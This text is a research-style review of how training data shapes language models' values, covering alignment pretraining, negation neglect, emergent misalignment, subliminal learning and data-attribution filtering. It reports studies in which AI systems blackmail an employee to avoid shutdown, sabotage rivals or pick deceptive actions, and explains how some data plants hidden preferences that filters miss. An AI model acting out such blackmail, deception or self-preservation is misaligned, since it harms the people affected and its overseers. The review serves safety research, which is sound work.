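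In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model from scratch only on 37 novels by ten women, including Austen, the Brontës and Mary Shelley. They ran 665 short prompts through it, such as "His wife", and looked for internal features that responded to eleven themes. They found many for women, marriage, family and society. A feature for marriage shows that the model represents the subject, but doesn't show whether it approves of marriage. They did not test the model's opinions or train a comparison model on other authors.

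A values test would probably be useless on this model, because with only 7.6 million tokens of training text it learned to sound like a 19th-century novel but not to make sense. In one sample, a woman smiles faintly, forbids someone to go to church and hopes that they won't be able to stay. Ten authors' novels are too little text to pretrain a model whose values anyone could measure, which is a practical obstacle to any experiment with a few carefully chosen authors.

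### Models trained on partisan sources

Political sources supply much more text, and political opinions are easier to score than character. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size. The collections came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets and Reddit forums, and a classifier removed hateful posts. The researchers then tested the models with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

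The models generally moved towards the politics of their sources. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-wing forums, though most of the other shifts were small. The study measured values of a sort, and it selected text by community rather than by each post's opinion. But it did not match topics, and as with *CommunityLM*, selecting by content would probably have had much the same effect.

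*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) looks for the same link in existing corpora. It reports that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones and that the imbalance correlates with most base models' policy positions. Its classifiers labeled each document by its language, positions and choice of issues, so the result concerns the documents' content rather than their authors' character. The correlation also doesn't show that the documents caused the models' positions.

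Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) matched topics most closely, in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They fine-tuned models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 articles, had each model debate simulated users, and measured how often it accepted or strengthened a user's argument. In the smaller of two Qwen models, changing the source moved the gap from 13.1 points in favour of left-leaning users to 1.2 points in favour of right-leaning ones. In the larger model, an 8.6-point gap in favour of left-leaning users almost disappeared.

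Here the models' behaviour towards people changed, not just their answers to a questionnaire. But articles on the same subject can make different claims, and the researchers did not match the articles' claims or wording. Grok, a language model, also wrote most of Grokipedia, so this is partly another result about machine-written text.

### Models trained only on old books

Some recent models learn entirely from writing that predates computers, so their pretraining includes no machine-written text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model pretrained on text up to 1913, almost 98% of it from Harvard's library collections. Its developers call the result "one possible 1913 worldview" and warn that the model may write things modern readers find offensive.

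*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock figure of antisemitic journalism, the Jewish innkeeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one generated an imitation population study that contradicted itself by listing 700,000 foreign Jews in a province with 82,000 Jews in total. A neutral opening phrase from a news report led to a birth notice. Because the first prompt named the subject, the example shows that a model trained on this text can reproduce its prejudice, but not that the prejudice affects everything the model writes.

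Even so, it is fairly direct evidence that a model trained only on people's writing can pick up their attitudes. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, is more cautious and notes that a model of people's texts may not be a model of their minds. The developers of these models also chose authors by when they lived. A library from 1913 includes work by both kind and cruel people, so training on all of it can show that a model picks up what they had in common, but not whether it would pick up their differences.

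## What happens when well-meaning authors describe bad characters?

An author filter would keep a well-meaning novelist's stories about villains who lie, scheme and kill, and a safety researcher's account of an AI system that deceives its developers. To predict such texts, a model has to learn how the characters behave as well as how the writers do, so a model trained only on good authors would still learn how bad characters behave.

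Whether the character or the writer affects an assistant more may depend on which of them the assistant resembles. A deceptive AI that a researcher describes resembles an assistant in one obvious way, since both are AI systems. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on training text about how AI systems behave, including stories and papers that people wrote as warnings. Researchers call the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment.

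### Models that read different things about AI

The main test of this idea is *Alignment Pretraining*, the 2026 study by Tice, Radmard and colleagues. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better documents, a stage called midtraining. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

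- The ordinary model read whatever the web text contained.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most text about AI, along with hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with other documents from the same corpus.
- The negative model read the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave.
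- The positive model read the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is bad but useful to an AI with aims of its own. In one example, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action, so random guessing would score about 50%.

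Six language models then wrote the synthetic documents. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, they produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation does the right thing and about as many in which it does the wrong thing. The documents imitate research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the other option. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up from March 2026, quotes a film outline in which an AI monitor called Astra chooses honesty and a news feature in which another monitor keeps quiet about a security flaw. The researchers wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, to check whether any effect spread to them.

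| Model | Before post-training: article questions | Before post-training: textbook questions | After post-training: article questions | After post-training: textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Negative | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Positive | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

This tests the effect of depicted characters because the authors' character did not vary. The same six models wrote both sets of documents for the same researchers, who wanted to make AI systems safer. A filter based on the authors' character would have treated the two sets alike, but before post-training, the models trained on them differed by 42 points on the article questions.

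Most of that difference comes from the good examples. The negative documents raised the score by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, because filtering out that writing lowered the score from 45% to 31%. Well-meaning researchers, journalists and novelists presumably wrote much of what the blocklist removed. But the blocklist also removed favourable and neutral writing about AI, so the result doesn't show that the warnings caused the harm.

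The documents also came close to training the models on the test itself, since they covered the same situations as the article questions. The textbook questions had the same format as the article questions and dealt with similar dangers. On a general personality test, the four kinds of training made little difference to traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Tice and colleagues suggest that their documents may have a fairly narrow effect. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so each result comes from one run.

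### What survives later training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million sample conversations and about 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The positive model's score rose slightly but was still the lowest. Telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the positive model's score on the article questions to 9%, and the ordinary model's only to 34%.

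The negative model ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on descriptions of bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to train away later, as may have happened with the models pretrained partly on 4chan posts. Timing seems to matter, however. When the researchers added the negative documents only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the score was 74% before post-training and 46% after. With positive documents added at the same point, the scores were 1% and 15%.

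Warnings about AI appear all over the web, so a model reads them throughout pretraining, which probably makes the more reassuring result the relevant one. But the researchers can't fully explain that result. The same negative model had already become better behaved early in midtraining, while still reading negative documents.

An earlier version of the study also tested the effect of harmless fine-tuning after post-training, by training the finished models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions. The ordinary and negative models returned most of the way to their scores from before post-training, while the filtered and positive models improved. If this holds more widely, post-training partly hides what a model learned about AI in pretraining, and later training to improve its abilities can expose it again. However, the positive documents did not reliably protect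 models against emergent misalignment.

OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. After pretraining, it trained one copy on 230,000 positive documents, another on 230,000 negative ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and similar tasks, partly by reinforcement learning, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and the effect of the negative documents tended to fade with the reasoning training.

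On more realistic tests, which matter most, the difference between positive and negative documents mostly disappeared. Both copies did at least as well as the third on tests of conversation, including one for deception. The positive copy did better on a blackmail test, but the negative copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers suggest that reading about misalignment may make it more salient to the model, whatever the AI in the document does. That would be good news for safety researchers who publish warnings.

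Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found more lasting effects in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained a small Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have, and then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmlessness. The model stayed ahead of one trained without the documents. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. The two studies also used different documents.

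### Can an author's disapproval get through?

A good author can guide the reader's judgement of a villain. A novelist can show what a murder does to the victim's family, and a safety researcher writing about a deceptive AI usually says outright that the deception would be a disaster. If a model learns these judgements along with the story, it might learn more about decency from a well-framed villain than from a blameless character. Tice and colleagues' positive documents often work a little like this, since the AI considers the bad action before rejecting it. The filtered model was trained on very little text about AI systems facing such choices, and it did much worse than the model trained on the positive documents.

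To test the effect of framing, researchers have to change the text around the bad conduct without changing the conduct itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closest to doing this for pretraining. It trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, of which 5.5% came from documents that a classifier had rated harmful. One model trained on these documents unchanged, and another did not learn from them. A third trained on them with short first-person moral comments inserted, averaging 53 tokens each. A language model wrote the comments following a constitution, and a marker for the assistant came before each one. An equal amount of harmless text also received comments.

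After identical post-training, the model trained on documents with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about AI 18 points less often than the model trained on the documents without comments. Filtering out the harmful documents didn't produce this improvement. Adding comments only at the end of pretraining didn't help with the dilemmas either, though it made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers. The advantage remained after further training on chemistry, although every model got worse.

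This is good evidence that the right comment can make harmful text useful, but these comments differ from an ordinary author's disapproval because they are in the assistant's own voice. In smaller models, the researchers tried third-person comments, which are much closer to what a novelist or reporter would write. These models followed the constitution barely better than models trained without comments. The comments also helped little on this test when the model read the harmful documents without being trained to predict them, so it apparently has to learn the harmful material as well as the response to it.

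The gain on moral dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same first-person values as the comments. With ordinary post-training answers, the persona from pretraining did not carry over fully to the assistant. A developer who wants to use the moral judgement of good authors may therefore have to connect it with the assistant during post-training.

Kutasov and colleagues compared training sets that all showed good conduct rather than bad conduct. They wrote scenarios that tempt an AI to do something unethical, such as sabotaging a rival system, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists. The share of misaligned responses on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training.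 The assistant still resisted in these transcripts, but it explained its values more often. Training on the best version of these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They gave each model documents discussing the principles it was supposed to follow, then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, depending on the principles each had in its documents. What a model learns from a character's good deed therefore seems to depend on the reason it associates with the deed.

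Simple condemnation may work much less well. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied "negation neglect", in which a model learns a claim as true although the training text says it is false. Labelling the claim as fictional did not prevent this. They also found that models can adopt bad behaviour from chat transcripts flagged as malicious. A model could in principle learn a claim together with its denial, but they found such solutions unstable under further training. These findings give strong reason to doubt that a safety researcher's stated disapproval will make a description of scheming harmless. However, a flag expresses disapproval more crudely than a good novel does, and chat transcripts are much closer than novels to what an assistant writes.

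A model can pick up subtler framing in a story. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, a language model wrote dialogues in which one person helps another with spreadsheets or offers emotional support, and a second model turned each dialogue into a story. In one version, the helper's spoken advice was friendly and correct, but their body language, such as fingers pausing over the keys, suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. After training on 4,000 of these stories, Kimi K2.6 was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task.

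The narration changed the assistant's preferences even though nobody in the stories had stated those preferences. But it did so by describing the character's feelings, which are different from the author's opinion of the character. If a novelist vividly describes a murderer's enjoyment of a killing, the model might learn the enjoyment and miss the novelist's horror. An experiment could test this by keeping the killing and the murderer's thoughts the same and changing only whether the narrator admires or condemns them, but none of these studies did so.

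### The characters an assistant copies

*Story Imprinting* shows that assistants copy human characters as well as AI ones, which matters because most villains in novels are human. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about a knowledgeable person giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the other person suddenly becomes rude, and the adviser responds by giving subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. When a user insulted the trained assistant in an ordinary chat, it gave harmful advice 16% of the time, compared with 0.9% after training only on harmless stories. It never did so when the user stayed polite.

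The assistant also copied some characters more than others. The researchers gave each type of character a harmless quirk. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The assistant was more likely to pick up the helpful characters' quirk, but when a system prompt made the model unhelpful, it favoured the dismissive characters' quirk instead. The researchers call this the affinity effect. They also found that the assistant copied characters from Yale or Cambridge more than otherwise identical ones from less prestigious universities.

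An obvious villain may do less harm than a likeable character with one serious fault. A kind, learned doctor who quietly poisons a rude patient has much more in common with a helpful assistant than a sneering murderer does. This matters for an author filter because a good novelist is more likely than a bad one to write such a character. The evidence comes from fine-tuning on short stories that repeat one pattern, with each story presented as the assistant's answer to a request. A single doctor in a pretraining corpus full of novels would have much less influence.

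### Fiction about good AI systems

If models learn from the AI characters they read about, developers could supply better ones. An overview on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, calls this "Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction". The stories are meant to give the model a detailed picture of how a good AI behaves in many situations, and to make that picture more prominent than familiar characters such as the robot rebel. Adding good stories is easier than finding and removing all the bad ones.

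In the first large test, Tice and colleagues added 5,219 rewritten public-domain books and stories to midtraining, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. In a separate test, they used 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token. Both collections worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas, though the special-token stories did improve on the ordinary model when the prompt told the model to act as that being. The researchers point out that much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and that their models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. The dilemma documents also had an advantage because they resembled the test.

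Anthropic had more success with larger models. Kutasov and colleagues were trying to stop Claude from blackmailing someone in a fictional test where an AI learns it faces shutdown and finds evidence of an employee's affair. They suspected Claude was treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and acting like AI characters often do in science fiction. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

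Training on documents about the constitution, together with many positive stories that were not about blackmail, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated what the characters were thinking. Adding these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have the same effect.

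According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. That claim goes somewhat beyond this evidence, because good stories can correct a fault that bad stories did not cause, and Anthropic has not reported training a Claude model without the science fiction.

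Critics have also pointed out that a story about an AI behaving well doesn't show whether the AI is sincere, because one that was only pretending would behave just as well until it was sure of getting away with something worse. In terms of the odds used earlier, the story is equally likely in either case, so it doesn't change them.

Supporters answer that stories can follow an AI for decades after people have stopped watching it closely. If an insincere AI would take each opportunity to seize power with a probability of 10%, then passing up 20 opportunities raises the odds that the AI in the story is sincere about eightfold. The odds don't rise at all if an insincere AI would wait for a later opportunity. A narrator can also establish that the character is sincere by describing its thoughts, as Anthropic's stories do. But this doesn't show that a model trained on the story is sincere, because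 a model with hidden aims could learn to predict such a story as well as a sincere one could.

Alexandre Variengien raises a different worry in *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026). A capable model might recognise millions of synthetic documents as fabrications, conclude that its developers had tried to deceive it, and take on the role of a child rebelling against controlling parents. Variengien calls this speculative. One commenter cites work by Slocum and colleagues, who found that the reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well a model absorbed its claims. The same commenter recommends telling models openly what the synthetic documents are for. Variengien replies that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion. Another commenter suggests giving more weight to real documents that encourage cooperation.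 This would avoid the fabrication and come close to author-level selection, but there may not be enough such documents.

### Alignment without good personas

Matthew Khoriaty thinks researchers should also test what happens when a model has no good characters to copy. In *Taking the Training Wheels Off* (2026), Khoriaty argues that current methods work largely by getting models to imitate decent people, real or fictional, such as Atticus Finch, the principled lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Finch never had superhuman abilities, so nobody knows whether he would remain good if he had them. A method that depends on imitating him could fail just when AI systems become most powerful.

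Khoriaty considered removing all writing about morality from the training data, but decided this would not be enough, because kind, helpful people write most textbooks and good computer code is itself helpful to whoever reads it. If so, good character is present in much of the text that an ordinary content filter would classify as unrelated to morality. Khoriaty also considered removing one virtue completely to see whether alignment methods could restore it without anyone telling the model what was missing, but could not find a virtue distinct enough to remove.

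The remaining proposal is "pessimal pretraining": pretraining a model on as much misaligned data as possible, then measuring how well post-training can align it. Some good personas would remain in the data, but post-training would get less help from them. Nobody has run this experiment. Tice and colleagues' negative model is a very mild version, and post-training improved it more than it improved the ordinary model. But 99% of the negative model's training data was ordinary text, which includes many good personas.

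One commenter objects that a model can learn how a good person reasons and apply that to new situations, without guessing what the person would have done. Khoriaty compares this to working out adult ethics from the kindest child in a group of 30 preschoolers. Khoriaty would be more convinced by a model that learned only values like those in *Beowulf* and worked out for itself that animal welfare matters. Another commenter expects methods much like today's to produce superintelligent AI soon, which would leave no time to develop an alternative to personas.

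A pessimal corpus could also help separate the effects of malicious writers from those of malicious characters. Researchers could train one model on a version written by malicious people about ordinary subjects, and another on a version written by decent people about malicious characters. If the same post-training worked less well on one model, that would suggest the text it was trained on does more lasting damage.

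## Can data attribution replace judgements about authors?

A developer who wants to keep bad traits out of a model could measure how each text affects the model, without considering the text's subject or judging its writer's character. They would remove the swindler's soup recipe only if training on it made the model more dishonest.

The most direct way to measure a text's effect is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for a million texts would take a million training runs, so researchers use training data attribution to estimate the effects instead. Influence functions estimate how each text changes the model's parameters. Projection methods compare the model's internal activity on a text with a direction that represents a trait.

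### Influence functions

The influence of a training text *z* on a query *q* is

score(*z*) = ∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*q*)

- The query *q* is an example of the behaviour the developer cares about, such as an answer that urges a pensioner to buy shares in a fake company.
- *L*(*z*) and *L*(*q*) are the model's losses on the two texts. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) has one number for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss on *z* rises as that parameter increases. The ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
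- *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data. It measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, gives more weight to changes that the other texts hardly resist.

A positive score means that training on *z* makes the answer *q* more likely. Removing *z* from a set of *n* texts should raise the loss on *q* by about score(*z*)/*n*.

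Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the training data constrain the first ten times as strongly as the second. Then *H* has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the query's gradient is (2, 1), multiplying it by *H*⁻¹ gives (0.2, 1).

| Training text | Gradient | Product of gradients, ignoring *H* | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | (1, 2) | 4 | 2.2 |
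| C | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.8 |

Text B has the most influence on the fraudulent answer, and C makes that answer slightly less likely. Text A looks the most harmful if we ignore the Hessian, but it affects only the parameter that the other texts strongly constrain. In a set of 1,000 texts, removing B would raise the loss on the fraudulent answer by only about 0.002, so developers remove many texts at once.

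For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries. A common method, EK-FAC, approximates it using much smaller matrices. A shortcut that takes less compute is to leave out the Hessian and compare the gradients directly. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is only roughly true of language models.

### Comparing a text with a trait

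Let *v* be the direction for a trait such as dishonesty, and let *a*(*x*, *y*) be the model's activity on a prompt *x* and a training answer *y*. The simplest projection score is

*v* · *a*(*x*, *y*)

It is high when the answer activates the trait. But a model learns little from an answer it would have given anyway, so a second version subtracts the activity on the model's own answer, *y*′:

*v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

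Training on an answer that scores 5 for dishonesty should change a model little if the model's own answer scores 4.8, but could change it a lot if the model's own answer scores −1.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used this difference to screen fine-tuning data. They derived their directions, which they called persona vectors, from prompts that ask for a trait and prompts that ask for its opposite. They showed that the score can pick out data that will give a model a particular persona.

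Kowal and colleagues combine the two families. Their method keeps the influence formula but replaces the query's gradient with the gradient of the model's activity along *v*. The developer therefore looks for texts that strengthen a trait, rather than texts that make one particular answer more likely. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer mainly to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the new method traced it to themes such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

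The researchers also show that the projection difference is a rough version of their own score, obtained by leaving out the Hessian and assuming that whatever the model learns from one text carries over unchanged to every other text. That is a large assumption, because emergent misalignment is a puzzle about what carries over from code or medicine to everything else.

### What filtering has achieved

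Jaburi and colleagues (2025) were among the first to apply influence functions to emergent misalignment. According to Epifano's *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), they ranked examples of bad medical advice by their influence on misaligned answers, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained the model. This reduced misalignment, but only about as much as removing the examples that a safety classifier flagged. Comparing gradients without the Hessian worked as well as EK-FAC.

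*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, on which Jaburi also worked, shows the size of the effect more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that the safety classifier WildGuard rated most harmful did not change the rate significantly.

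Influence therefore measures something that a harmfulness rating misses, though the researchers could not work out what. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Part of the difference may also come from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

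Influence scores also depend on the model. For two runs of the same model, the rank correlation between scores was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. The scores work best on the model that produced them, but a developer could reuse a list of honest authors for every new model, because an author's honesty does not depend on the model.

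Kowal and colleagues tested four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and mistaken mathematics. On all four, their method reduced a model's "evil" score more than ordinary influence functions did. The projection scores did well when the bad data resembled the test questions. On the mathematics dataset, the simplest projection score sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, as we might expect if the assumption about carrying over is wrong.

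They also tried the OpenAssistant conversations, which people wrote. About 2% to 3% of these are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that ranked safest on the simplest projection score produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All the evil scores are low, but this is one of the few tests of attribution on human writing.

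The simplest projection took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the influence method, not counting computing the Hessian. At those rates, one such machine would need about 450 years to score the 250 billion pages of Common Crawl with the projection, and about 9,300 years with the influence method. Ten thousand machines would cut those times to about 16 days and 11 months. Attribution is practical for fine-tuning data, but a developer could probably apply the influence method only to a sample of a pretraining corpus.

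### Predicting the effect before training

Influence functions usually need a model that has already gone wrong, because the query comes from its bad answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict the change beforehand. They average an untrained model's internal activity over a candidate dataset, add a multiple of this average to the activity while the model answers test questions, and see how the answers change. ("Untrained" here means not yet fine-tuned on that dataset.)

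They tested the method on datasets that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge found nothing in them. The table gives the share of Qwen3's answers that named the favoured item.

| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
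| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers also reported the best result over a range of multiples, and a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome may have no way to choose the multiple. The method scores whole datasets, and the researchers leave scoring single examples to future work. A developer could therefore use it to score one author's collected writings, but not to decide which of them to drop.

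*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of gradients or projections. The model reads the dataset and forecasts whether fine-tuning on it will make a given fault, such as deception or flattery, noticeably worse. The benchmark has over 5,000 such questions. Leading models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

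The researchers did better by splitting the task. One model searches the dataset for corrupting patterns and writes a report. A second reads the report and scores how coherent and deliberate the corruption is, that is, whether it looks like a trait the trained model would adopt or like scattered noise. A simple statistical formula combines two scores of this kind with the fault's usual frequency and the target model's existing tendency towards it. This system scored 0.801. Its formula relies almost entirely on the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour, rather than on its push towards the fault in question.

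Asking whether errors look deliberate is close to judging the implied author. The most useful clue was a general one, as we would expect if the model had learned a character rather than a specific habit.

The researchers gave the forecasts to a classifier that decides which examples to drop. On a test set that mixed harmless answers with flattery and deliberately poor code, the classifier decided better with the forecasts than without them, and it found bad examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter missed. The researchers then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. In multiple-choice tests of four models, misalignment rose least after training on the data filtered with forecasts, although the ordinary classifier tied on one model. Compared with deleting the same number of examples at random, the results were mixed. In Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing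 models, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

### Where a model's values change

Most of these studies look for faults such as evil or flattery. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) takes in a much wider range of values. The researchers gave Olmo 3 a test of 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. They repeated it after each stage of training:

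- The base model complied with harmful requests, as we would expect of a plain text predictor.
- Fine-tuning on sample conversations, some of them about safety, made it safer.
- Training on preferences between pairs of answers made it less safe again.
- Reinforcement learning changed little, probably because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

Nobody had intended the third change. The researchers then tried to predict changes of this kind from only the training data and the earlier model. They represented each value and each training example as a direction, then ranked the values by how closely the examples lined up with them on average. One version used the model's internal activity, and another used text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model. Both usually did better than chance. Embeddings worked better for fine-tuning, and internal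 activity worked better for preference training.

The exception was a version of Olmo fine-tuned on buggy code, in which some safety-related values fell. The embeddings failed to predict this because they reflected only ordinary programming questions, but the model's internal activity predicted it moderately well. Judging data by topic can therefore miss an effect like this, though a competent programmer reading the code would have noticed the bugs.

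A confounder weakens these results. For many of the values, a refusal is the strongest way to show the value. For example, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining to copy a book. If training makes a model refuse more often, dozens of values seem to rise together, and a method that detects only the change in refusals will seem to predict them all. The researchers wrote a new test without refusals, but the safety-related values still moved together to some extent. The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive".

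They found that training on one preference dataset made Olmo less safe, even though the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, because the preferred answers were still much less safe than those Olmo already gave. Text by a fairly honest person might likewise make a very honest model less honest. They also found that 1% of a dataset predicted its effect about as well as the whole, so the values seem to be spread thinly throughout the data, in which case removing a few bad texts would do little.

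The researchers add that ranking training examples by attribution score does not explain a model's behaviour. After preference training, Olmo began to validate users' psychotic beliefs. The example with the highest score favoured complying with a request, and the one with the lowest favoured refusing. Every behaviour has a highest-scoring example, and the ranking does not show why the examples that opposed the behaviour did not prevent it.

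### Behaviour that filtering does not remove

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report the most discouraging results. They trained a low-compute version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours it had learned, including bold formatting, left-leaning answers and telling users their feelings are valid. They scored the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25% for each behaviour and retrained. With few exceptions, refusals were the only behaviour that this reduced more than random removal did. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say it less.

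Training on coding problems alone also produced left-leaning answers. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned an assistant persona with these traits before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-like data brings it out. If so, filtering fine-tuning data by author would fail too, because the programmers who wrote the coding examples may not have expressed any political opinions. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of Olmo, which suggests that selection has to happen earlier in training.

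Their methods did work when the harmful data covered one narrow topic. The researchers mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed the half each method ranked worst.

| Method | Share of bad advice removed | Misalignment rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activity before and after training | 68% | 6.1% |
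| Classifier on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads each text | 97% | 0.0% |

When the bad text is openly bad, reading it works best. Results from a broader benchmark, *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), are compatible with this. No attribution method was best at every task, and simpler methods were sometimes competitive.

Deleting bad data may achieve little if much of it remains. Epifano fine-tuned a model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and harmless chat, and 28.5% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Deleting a random half of the bad advice lowered this only to 26.3%, while replacing that half with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. An author filter that removed only half the bad authors might therefore change a model's values very little, and developers might do better to replace the removed text with good authors' answers to the same questions.

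Attribution would be most valuable for subliminal data, where reading each text is useless. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried EK-FAC, the cosine between gradients, and a version of the cosine that subtracts the average score for 16 other animals. They tested these methods on lists of numbers from teacher models with a favourite animal, using three models and three animals for each.

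Filtering worked well for some pairs of model and animal and badly for others. With Qwen and dogs, training on the highest-scoring 30% of the lists produced the whole preference, while training on the lowest-scoring lists reduced the student's preference for dogs below its level before training. With Qwen and elephants, the ranking was much less reliable. With Olmo, scores for whole lists were almost useless except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

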